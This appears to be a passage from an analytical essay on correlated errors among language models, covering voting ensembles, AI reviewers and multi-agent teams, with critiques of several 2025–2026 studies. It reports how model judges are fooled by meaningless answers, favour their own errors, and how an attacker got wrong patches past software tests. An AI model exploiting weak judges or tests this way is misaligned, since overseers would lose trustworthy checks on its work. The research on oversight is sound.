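Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method fails only on bank accounts and the other only on insurance companies, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. If both tend to fail on the same companies, most of the benefit of using two methods is lost. For AI workers, the obvious way to get a different method is to use a different model.

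### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with this again. Whether the versions share mistakes matters here, as it does whenever a program polls several models. Most measurements concern models answering the same question, as they would in a vote, and there is plenty of evidence that shared errors weaken votes. For workers on different parts, Ali's results so far give little reason to expect clustering of errors to bring the unchecked 20-part report much below 64%.

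*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

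When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average partner about 5 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

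The errors of more accurate models overlap more, which fits the idea that improvement first removes the mistakes only one model makes. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors because it makes few real ones.

The 60% measures *agreement given error*, meaning how often two wrong answers match. It can't be used as ρ in the common-shock formula, because ρ measures how often two workers are wrong on the same question, whichever wrong answers they give. Two models could have independent errors and still give matching answers every time both were wrong.

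In a small vote among good workers, the correlation between errors matters far more than whether wrong answers match. Suppose three workers each have a 5% error rate and the program breaks ties at random. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 0.57% of questions when wrong answers match a third of the time, 0.63% when they match 60% of the time, and 0.725% when they always match. A correlation of 0.3 raises the vote's error rate to 2.0%. On hard questions and in larger votes, whether wrong answers match can decide the result. If workers are right only 40% of the time and their wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the right answer wins a large vote with 40% against 20% for each rival. If the wrong answers all match, the right answer loses 40 to 60.

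### A vote among fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

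Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but that is only part of the explanation. The vote also counted the weakest model, which got 57.7% right, equally with the best. Even so, it scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. Voting was therefore better than picking a model blindly, but worse than using the best model alone if someone already knew which one that was.

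If fifteen voters were each right 74.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their vote would be wrong on about 2% of questions. The actual vote was wrong on 15.7%, roughly eight times the rate expected without shared errors.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure gives very little support to their conclusion that the models collectively know the answer. It is also a poor guide to how much a good selector could recover.

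The hardest questions show that a shared error can start outside the models. Some were about a document that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Another had an answer option that gave one number in words and a different one in figures. Changing the mix of models wouldn't help with any of these, but supplying the missing document might help where there was one.

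When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, models of similar strength were grouped together, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Two strong models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement mainly reflects accuracy. The result is therefore consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding about shared developers.

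### Can a better choice of models reduce the overlap?

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied which models to combine when the budget allows only a few. They model shared errors by giving each worker a hidden score on each question. The score combines a factor common to all workers, which can be thought of as how easy the question is, with the worker's own random variation. A worker is wrong if its score falls below a threshold set to give the right overall error rate.

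If the common factor is low enough, more than half of the workers are wrong and a large vote fails. For workers with equal error rates and equal correlations, this happens with probability

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no way of combining the answers can do better, however many workers there are. At p = 5% and ρ = 0.5 the floor is 1.0%.

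This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between errors. When workers are wrong 5% of the time, a score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.2. Anyone comparing studies has to check which correlation each study reports.

Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into two true-or-false questions. Score correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between the families they selected. Picking the most accurate models produced an ensemble made up mostly of OpenAI models. Their method instead adds models one at a time, choosing the one whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. Its best ensemble had five models from four developers and was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared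 with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

That is a small gain for five times the calls. In one run, the best model alone was wrong on 16.9% of questions, so combining the five most accurate models did no better than using the best one. To estimate how the models' errors overlap, the method also needs a large set of questions with known answers, which the owner of a company survey may not have.

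Choosing models only because they differ also works badly. Another method in the same test penalised any overlap in answers. After the strongest model, it added two of the weakest, which were right only about two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. No selection method could gain much on film reviews, where all the models were right 91% to 96% of the time and their score correlation averaged 0.90.

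## How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

Most of the examples so far assumed a reviewer that flags 80% of wrong parts, and some assumed that it also flags 10% of right ones. Measured rates vary widely. Some language models accept half of the wrong answers they see, and others reject a third of the right ones. A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the workers it checks, in which case even a second reviewer may catch few additional errors.

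### Why accuracy is not enough

Many papers report only a reviewer's *accuracy*, the share of its verdicts that are right. This figure mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on how many of the items are wrong:

accuracy = pd + (1 − p)(1 − f)

When workers are wrong 5% of the time, a review program that accepts everything has an accuracy of 95%, but it catches no errors, so 64.2% of 20-part reports still fail. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors (d) and rejects 10% of correct parts (f) has a lower accuracy, 89.5%, yet redoing each part until the reviewer accepts it cuts the failure rate to 20.7%.

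The same reviewer can also get very different accuracy scores on different tests. With d = 49% and f = 7%, it is right 91% of the time if 5% of the items are wrong, but 71% of the time if half of them are. Many pairs of d and f give the same accuracy even when the share of wrong items is fixed, so accuracy and that share aren't enough to calculate d and f.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models on nine sets of questions. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate reviewers, but the extra accuracy brought no extra benefit when they reviewed their own answers. Lu and colleagues recommend a different measure, *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It predicted the actual improvement well in a test of 144 pairs of worker and reviewer, in which the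 worker could retry up to ten times.

A reviewer's d and f vary with the workers and problems it reviews. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that how well a reviewer recognises right answers depends on the difficulty of the problem, while how easily it detects errors depends on the strength of the worker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a reviewer whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the workers got stronger. The same reviewer rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

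### Measured detection and false alarm rates

The table gives rates for several kinds of reviewer. The last column shows the result of using these rates in the formula for retrying until the reviewer accepts, with 20 parts and workers who are wrong 5% of the time. The two rows for olympiad maths use counts from Tanveer's experiment, and the row for programming tests uses figures from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024).

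| Reviewer and material | Share of items wrong | Detection rate (d) | False alarm rate (f) | 20-part reports that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar: average of eight model judges, competition maths | 22% | 49% | 7% | 43% |
| Gupta and Joshi: a model judge, competition maths | Not reported | 66% | 16% | 34% |
| Gupta and Joshi: AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores answers, on planted errors | Not reported | 98% | 39% | 3% |
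| Gupta and Joshi: a program with the answer key, competition maths | Not reported | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tanveer: worker reviews itself, olympiad maths | 48% | 85% | 35% | 21% |
| Tanveer: gpt-oss-20b reviews the same answers | 48% | 56% | 2% | 37% |
| Stroebl and colleagues: standard tests, programs by Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 75% | 0% | 23% |

The last column is useful for comparing the rows but is not a forecast. In the tests where the share of wrong items is known, the workers were wrong far more than 5% of the time. A worker that rarely makes mistakes may make ones that are harder to spot.

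Iyengar's figures come from a data set published with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, answered each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark 100 times, and eight language models judged every answer. Of the 50,000 answers, 11,015 were wrong. On average, the judges accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the right ones. Newer judges may well do better, but newer workers also make fewer obvious mistakes for them to find.

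The AceMath model looks like the best reviewer that doesn't need an answer key. However, its test used wrong answers that people or programs had made by corrupting correct ones, and these errors may be easier to notice than a worker's own. It would also reject so many correct parts that a 20-part report would take about 35 worker calls.

Most of the evidence on agents is about programming. Iyengar had an agent write patches for 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A language model reviewer then estimated the probability that each patch was right. With a single attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Rejecting every patch that scored below 50% cut this to 25.1%, so the reviewer must have rejected about 23% of the right patches, and without a second attempt those bugs stayed unfixed.

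Results on maths and code may also overstate how well AI reviewers catch errors in other kinds of work. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from review on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of fact. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but checking who sits on a company's board takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A reviewer of the company survey would therefore need access to sources, not only the model's memory.

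### Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

Ordinary programs can check some work without a language model. They tend to make different mistakes than model judges do, though not always fewer.

A program that checks answers against a key mostly errs by rejecting right ones, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the worker wrote "0.5". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. Rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of right answers in maths on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They rarely accept wrong answers, although one checker accepted any answer that was off by one whenever the right number was 10,000 or more. Such programs can't check the 20-part report, because they need an answer key, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the workers.

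Software tests make the opposite error, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Stroebl and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and the model's program also turned them into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues report a 0% false alarm rate because they left out problems on which the standard tests rejected code that passed a much larger set of tests.

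Tests written by a language model can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to repair weak software tests with a model, in which 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. In the same study, an attacker that was allowed repeated attempts to find gaps in the tests produced a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure shows how often the tests can be exploited, but it isn't the rate at which they miss ordinary workers' errors.

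A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by formal rules, so it catches close to 100% of errors in the proof. But a person or program still has to translate the original problem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. One system in the survey translated ordinary maths answers automatically before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

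Model judges can check almost anything, including prose, but they are easy to fool. Some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of answers across a set of such meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A worker attempting the task would rarely submit such an answer, but a program that retries until the judge accepts will eventually pass along an empty or broken output if the judge tends to approve those.

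### Do better workers make errors that are harder to catch?

Stroebl and colleagues had models of different strengths write programs for two similar benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The standard tests acted as the reviewer, and a much larger set of tests was used to check whether each program was correct. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often.

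Iyengar calculated a different share from the same kind of data and got a seemingly opposite result. The tests accepted a larger share of the *wrong* programs when stronger models had written them. On HumanEval, this share, averaged over tasks, ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The 17 models ranked in almost the same order by this measure as by ability. The result was similar for ten models on MBPP.

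Both findings can hold because the first is about accepted programs and the second is about wrong ones. Suppose a weak model gets 90% of programs wrong and a strong one gets 13% wrong, with the tests accepting 1.5% and 31% of the wrong programs respectively:

| Per 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong and accepted | 13.5 | 40.3 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

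The strong model's errors get past the tests about 20 times as often as the weak model's, but it makes so few errors that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Its errors probably pass more often because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's often don't work at all.

In the review formulas, a better worker usually lowers both the error rate p and the detection rate d. If workers improve from a 5% error rate to 1% and the reviewer's detection rate stays at 80%, the failure rate of the 20-part report falls from 18.2% to 3.9%. If the detection rate drops to 50% because only the subtle errors remain, the failure rate falls only to 9.5%.

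For reviewers that give a score, Iyengar traces the effect to calibration. He compared Llama-3.1-70B with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, using 19 scoring models. With one fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When he reset the pass mark so that 90% of each worker's right answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would give. The scoring models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. A developer can correct this by setting a new pass mark whenever the worker changes, but a reviewer that only passes or fails answers has no pass mark to adjust.

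### The ceiling on accepted answers

More retries make an accepted answer more likely to turn up, but no more likely to be right. If A is the probability that the reviewer accepts any one attempt and p' is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the probability of getting a right answer within N attempts is

P(right answer) = (1 − p')(1 − (1 − A)<sup>N</sup>)

Iyengar proves this for attempts that are independent within a task. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, and the result approaches the ceiling 1 − p'.

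If a worker is wrong half the time and the average judge from the MATH-500 data checks its answers, the program gets an accepted right answer 46.6% of the time with one attempt. This is slightly less than the 50% it would get without the judge, because the judge rejects some right answers. The rate rises to 63.3% with three attempts and 64.7% with unlimited attempts, so nearly all the benefit of retrying comes within the first three attempts.

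Selecting among the answers that judges accepted raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 78% to about 81%, below the 87% ceiling that the formula gives from the judges' average rates. It probably fell short because the wrong answers cluster on certain problems. The model was right more than 90% of the time on 61% of the problems but less than 10% of the time on 7% of them, where another attempt usually gives another wrong answer.

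The ceiling also limits how far a cheap worker can replace a good one. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o on HumanEval, even with unlimited retries. Retrying can also do harm if a wrong program is worse than none. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to give up after at most five attempts. By then, most of the easy problems had been solved, and an accepted solution to one of the remaining problems was more likely to be wrong.

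### When more judges make accepted answers worse

Asking several judges and going with the majority raises the ceiling if most wrong answers fool only a minority of judges. Suppose a wrong answer would fool a quarter of the judges. A single judge accepts it 25% of the time, but a majority of nine independently chosen judges accepts it only 5% of the time. If it would fool three quarters of them, a majority of nine accepts it 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a single judge.

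Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, about 15% of the answers would have fooled that many.

But right answers benefit from a majority too, because most judges recognise most of them. Let F<sub>k</sub> be the share of wrong answers that a majority of k judges accepts, and T<sub>k</sub> the share of right answers. For a given question, going from one judge to k judges lowers the ceiling if and only if

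F<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>

The extra judges do harm if they increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer by a larger factor than the chance of accepting a right one.

| Nine judge calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 (50.7% to 53.4%) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 (93.1% to 95.5%) | × 1.07 |
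| Change in final accuracy, 4 to 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The condition holds for MATH-500 as a whole and for 61% of its problems individually. It does not hold for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. The harm on MATH-500 was tiny, though, and the main drawback was eight wasted calls per answer.

It is hard to predict which case applies. Extra judges helped on GPQA, the set that was harder for the worker, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was right 43% of the time there and 78% of the time on MATH-500. A score that combined many reviewers showed the reverse pattern. It picked right answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, well above the judges, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, below a single judge.

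### Errors that the reviewer can't see

An error that fools almost every judge is a *blind spot*. In the simplest model, a share s of the workers' errors is completely invisible to the reviewer, and it catches the rest at its usual rate d. Its actual detection rate is then

d(1 − s)

Anchan and Sen assume the same form in their model but do not measure it. With d = 80% and s = 30%, the reviewer catches only 56% of errors. That leaves 2.2% of parts wrong instead of 1%, and 35.9% of 20-part reports fail instead of 18.2%.

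A second reviewer with the same blind spots gets another chance only at the visible errors. Of every 100 errors, 30 are invisible to both reviewers. The first reviewer misses 14 of the other 70, and the second misses about three of those 14, so about 33 remain. The table assumes perfect repairs and no false alarms:

| Review | Errors that remain | 20-part reports that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64.2% |
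| One reviewer, 30% of errors invisible | 44% | 35.9% |
| Two reviewers, the same 30% invisible to both | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Any number of reviewers, the same 30% invisible to all | At least 30% | At least 26.1% |
| Two reviewers, each with its own unrelated 30% blind spot | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| One reviewer, no blind spots | 20% | 18.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, no blind spots | 4% | 3.9% |

Adding one reviewer with different blind spots from the first catches more errors than adding any number with the same blind spots. A second reviewer of either kind also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of correct parts, independently of each other, and the program acts on a flag from either, it will act on false alarms for 19% of correct parts.

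The correction for s is needed if d comes from a test on planted errors or another model's errors, because the reviewer may have blind spots for these workers' errors that the test didn't reveal. If d comes from a test on a fair sample of these workers' own errors, it already reflects those blind spots, and the correction would count them twice.

Even then, a measured catch rate of 80% is little help in predicting how much a second reviewer of the same kind would add. If the first reviewer missed the other 20% of errors at random, a second would cut the report's failure rate from 18.2% to 3.9%, but if the second can't detect any of them either, the rate would stay at 18.2%. Finding out requires testing the second reviewer on the errors that the first one missed.

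### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges from different companies overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, labelled 1,000 items in each of three data sets. In two of the data sets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

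| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Majority of nine right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall against independent judges | 22 points | 14 points | 8 points |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. These 51 items account for about 16% of an average judge's errors, and no method of combining the verdicts could be expected to fix them, because no judge had the right answer. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items but all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those (9%), so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it looks.

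Adding more judges or weighting their votes barely helped. Five judges provided 2.0 effective votes, and nine provided 2.2. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when given the correct answers.

Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall, 7% on MNLI in the main analysis. But the analysis counts an item as difficult if people disagreed about it, so an item that is easy for people and hard for every language model would count as lost independence, although it might equally be called difficult for models. This distinction matters for explaining the overlap but not for predicting how well a panel will do. The comparison with the best single judge also slightly favours that judge, because it was picked after the results were known.

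These tasks measure labelling rather than finding errors in someone's work, so the correlations can't be used directly in the review formulas. The test closest to actual review was RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers and the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

### Should a different model do the reviewing?

If a model got a part wrong because it had learned something false, a fresh copy of it will probably accept the part for the same reason. A different model is more likely to catch the error. Several studies support this, though other effects are easy to mistake for it.

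*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether reviewers that accept most of their own wrong answers favor their own work or are lenient with everyone. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers, its own and the other five models'. After adjustment for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each worker's errors were, all six models were still significantly more likely to accept their own errors.

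Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in text. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models of the same family, and review by a different family usually brought the largest gain. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted, even across families. Differences in ability could explain some of this, however. When a strong model reviews other families, many of the workers are weaker than it is, and their errors are easier to spot than its own. *Verification Mirage* avoids this problem by adjusting for the worker.

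*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that AI models are generally worse at supervising models similar to themselves. Its tests paired judges such as Google's Gemma 2 27B with 38 models from six developers, including several from the Gemma family.

Lu and colleagues found that older model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking their own answers, while newer reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing. This may be because the newer models already check their work while solving the problem, so a separate review mostly repeats that check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families.

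A different model is also not necessarily a better reviewer. It may be too weak to follow the work, and strong models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as the leaderboard comparisons showed. In Tanveer's olympiad test, gpt-oss-20b caught fewer wrong solutions than the worker did, but it also rejected far fewer right ones.

Which of those two reviewers is better depends on what the program does with a flagged part. When the worker revised rejected solutions, gpt-oss-20b was the better choice because it put fewer correct solutions at risk. If the program discards a flagged part and starts again, false alarms do little damage and catching more errors matters most. With 20 parts and a 5% worker error rate, the retry formula gives a failure rate of 21% of reports with self-review and 37% with gpt-oss-20b, though self-review needs about 32 worker calls instead of 21. Self-review's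 advantage would shrink if the worker kept making the same mistake on a part and failing to see it, because every retry would give the mistake another chance to get through.

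## What has been measured in whole multi-agent systems?

The formulas so far take the worker error rate and the detection rate as given. In a working system, both depend on how the coordinator divides the job, and few studies measure them separately. Most studies compare the number of tasks a team of agents completes with the number one agent completes alone.

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The paper is the journal version of their 2025 preprint on agent systems. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

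Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, normally with three workers each:

- In an *independent* team, the workers don't communicate, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator (a coordinating model) hands out the work, checks what comes back and combines it, for up to five rounds.
- In a *decentralized* team, the workers debate one another's answers for three rounds.
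- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

The table shows how often one agent and two of the team types succeeded. The last two columns show each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a number above 1 means the team failed more often. Three of the figures for independent teams are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

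| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team | Failure ratio, independent | Failure ratio, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
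| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

The study's main results are relative changes in success rate compared with a single agent. Centralized teams did 80.8% better on financial analysis, and independent teams did 70% worse on planning. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, so the number of agents alone is a poor guide to whether a system will do better.

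### The 17.2-fold figure

A widely repeated claim from the study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized ones only 4.4-fold. On Google's research blog in January 2026, Kim and colleagues defined this amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". But a mistake can't reach the final result more than 100% of the time, so 17.2 can't be a rate in that sense. The obvious alternative is to read it as a ratio, meaning that unchecked teams fail 17.2 times as often as one agent. The success rates in the preprint rule that out too:

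| | Tasks failed | Compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Decentralized | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 |

One agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have had a ratio of only 1.87. (Kim and colleagues present these averages as covering all six benchmarks, but they seem to cover only the four in the first version of the preprint. Averaging over all six gives failure rates of about 54% for one agent, 62% for independent teams and 56% for centralized ones, which puts the ratios at 1.14 and 1.03.)

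In the revised preprint, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. The first is the ratio of task failure rates, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The second, which produced the figures 17.2 and 4.4, is the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in the execution traces (the logs of what the agents did) and describe the method in words, without a formula. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the journal version.

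The independent teams' amplification figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Workers in these teams send each other no messages, and in a separate count of error types, Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them. Independent teams also took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, while centralized teams, which had the lower amplification figure, took 3.8 times as many.

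*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless cites 17.2 and 4.4 as measured amplification factors. It also gives a theorem that, by the union bound, n independent workers can fail at most n times as often as one. Kim and colleagues' teams had three workers, so the theorem's limit for them is 3, which both figures exceed. If the figures were failure ratios, they would also suggest that the orchestrator catches about 74% of errors. The actual failure rates suggest that it catches far fewer. If each task had three parts that all had to be right, and errors were independent, a review would need to remove only about 20% of errors to lower the failure rate from 63.0% to 53.7%.

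Another reason to expect a ratio close to 1 is that the fair comparison for a team is one worker who does every part. In the 20-part report, each worker on the team gets its part wrong 5% of the time. If one worker writes all 20 parts and also gets each wrong 5% of the time, independently, its report fails 64.2% of the time, the same as the team's. Splitting an all-parts task therefore changes the failure rate only if it changes the error rate on each part, adds mistakes when agents hand over or merge their work, or adds checks.

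### Does amplification predict which teams do badly?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how success varies with each factor when the others stay fixed. The amplification figure had no significant effect of its own (P = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant), and its effect was not significantly larger on tasks that required many tools.

The amplification figure did interact significantly with the single agent's success rate (P = 0.022, or 0.030 after a correction for configurations that share a benchmark). The coefficient is negative, so teams with a high amplification figure lose more performance on tasks that one agent already does well. This result remains in the journal abstract as "baseline-scaled error amplification".

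The interaction is weak evidence that errors spread between agents. Kim and colleagues use a single amplification figure for each architecture across every model and benchmark, so the figure works much like a label for the architecture in the regression. Anything else that sets independent teams apart, such as having no orchestrator to divide the work, could produce the same pattern. The regression also tests 19 coefficients, and this interaction isn't among the three that survive correction for multiple tests. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the interaction survives the benchmark correction. One passage lists it among the results that do, but according to another, only the effect of the single agent's success rate does.

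The coordination measures added little predictive power. A statistical model using only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success among configurations held out from fitting. Adding the coordination measures, the single agent's success rate and all the interaction terms raised this to 37.3%.

### Fewer errors but the same number of failures

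Kim and colleagues also report that teams with some form of checking (all except the independent ones) reduced errors by 22.7% on average (95% confidence interval: 20.1% to 25.3%). The task failure rate, however, stayed between 52.3% and 54.8%, whereas a 22.7% reduction in failed tasks would have lowered it from 53.4% to 41.3%.

The two results may measure different things. Kim and colleagues report the 22.7% as a reduction in the factual error rate, which they measured with separate validators for each benchmark. That rate can fall without more answers being correct, because an answer with two mistakes instead of three is still wrong. But a reduction of that size should usually make some answers correct. In the 20-part report, cutting the error rate per part by 22.7% would lower the failure rate from 64.2% to 54.5%. Perhaps the teams lost as many tasks to new problems as they gained from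 checking, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm this. The narrow confidence interval is also surprising, because the effect on failed tasks varied so much. Centralized teams had 43% fewer failures than one agent on financial analysis and 66% more on planning.

Judging by the counts of error types, an orchestrator seems to help most with *context omission*, where an agent leaves out something established earlier. The rate was 8.3% in centralized teams, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 66.8% reduction, which is measured from roughly the top of the baseline range; measured from the bottom, it would be 47%. Extra communication also introduced new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

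### Why the task matters so much

The execution traces suggest why financial analysis and planning had such different results. A question about a merger involves regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, and three workers can research these separately. A single agent went through the sources one after another and often didn't cover enough of them.

In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft an item from the materials it has. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team had one worker look up the recipe and another look up the inventory. Both lookups were trivial, and only the third worker did anything necessary. As The Decoder points out, each crafting action also changes the inventory that later actions depend on, so the steps don't divide well among agents.

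*CooperBench* (2026) tested a case in between, in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. Both features have to work in either case, so multiplying the chances of success for two parts doesn't explain the gap. A pair has the added problem that the agents can make incompatible changes, even if each change would work alone. Anthropic found in tests with much larger groups that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in big software projects.

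The company survey is more like the financial questions, since a worker can research one company without waiting for another worker's result. It would be more like the coding task if the report had to rank the companies or use the same accounting definitions throughout.

### What the comparison can't separate

Centralized teams did better than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the orchestrator's review. The orchestrator also divides the task, sends workers back for further rounds and writes the final answer, and the study has no architecture in which an orchestrator does all of this without checking the results.

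In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues built centralized teams for web research from one strong and one weak model of the same family. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three families, scoring 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. This hints that catching errors is not the orchestrator's main contribution, because if it were, a strong orchestrator should have made more of a difference. However, the differences are small for a benchmark of 100 tasks.

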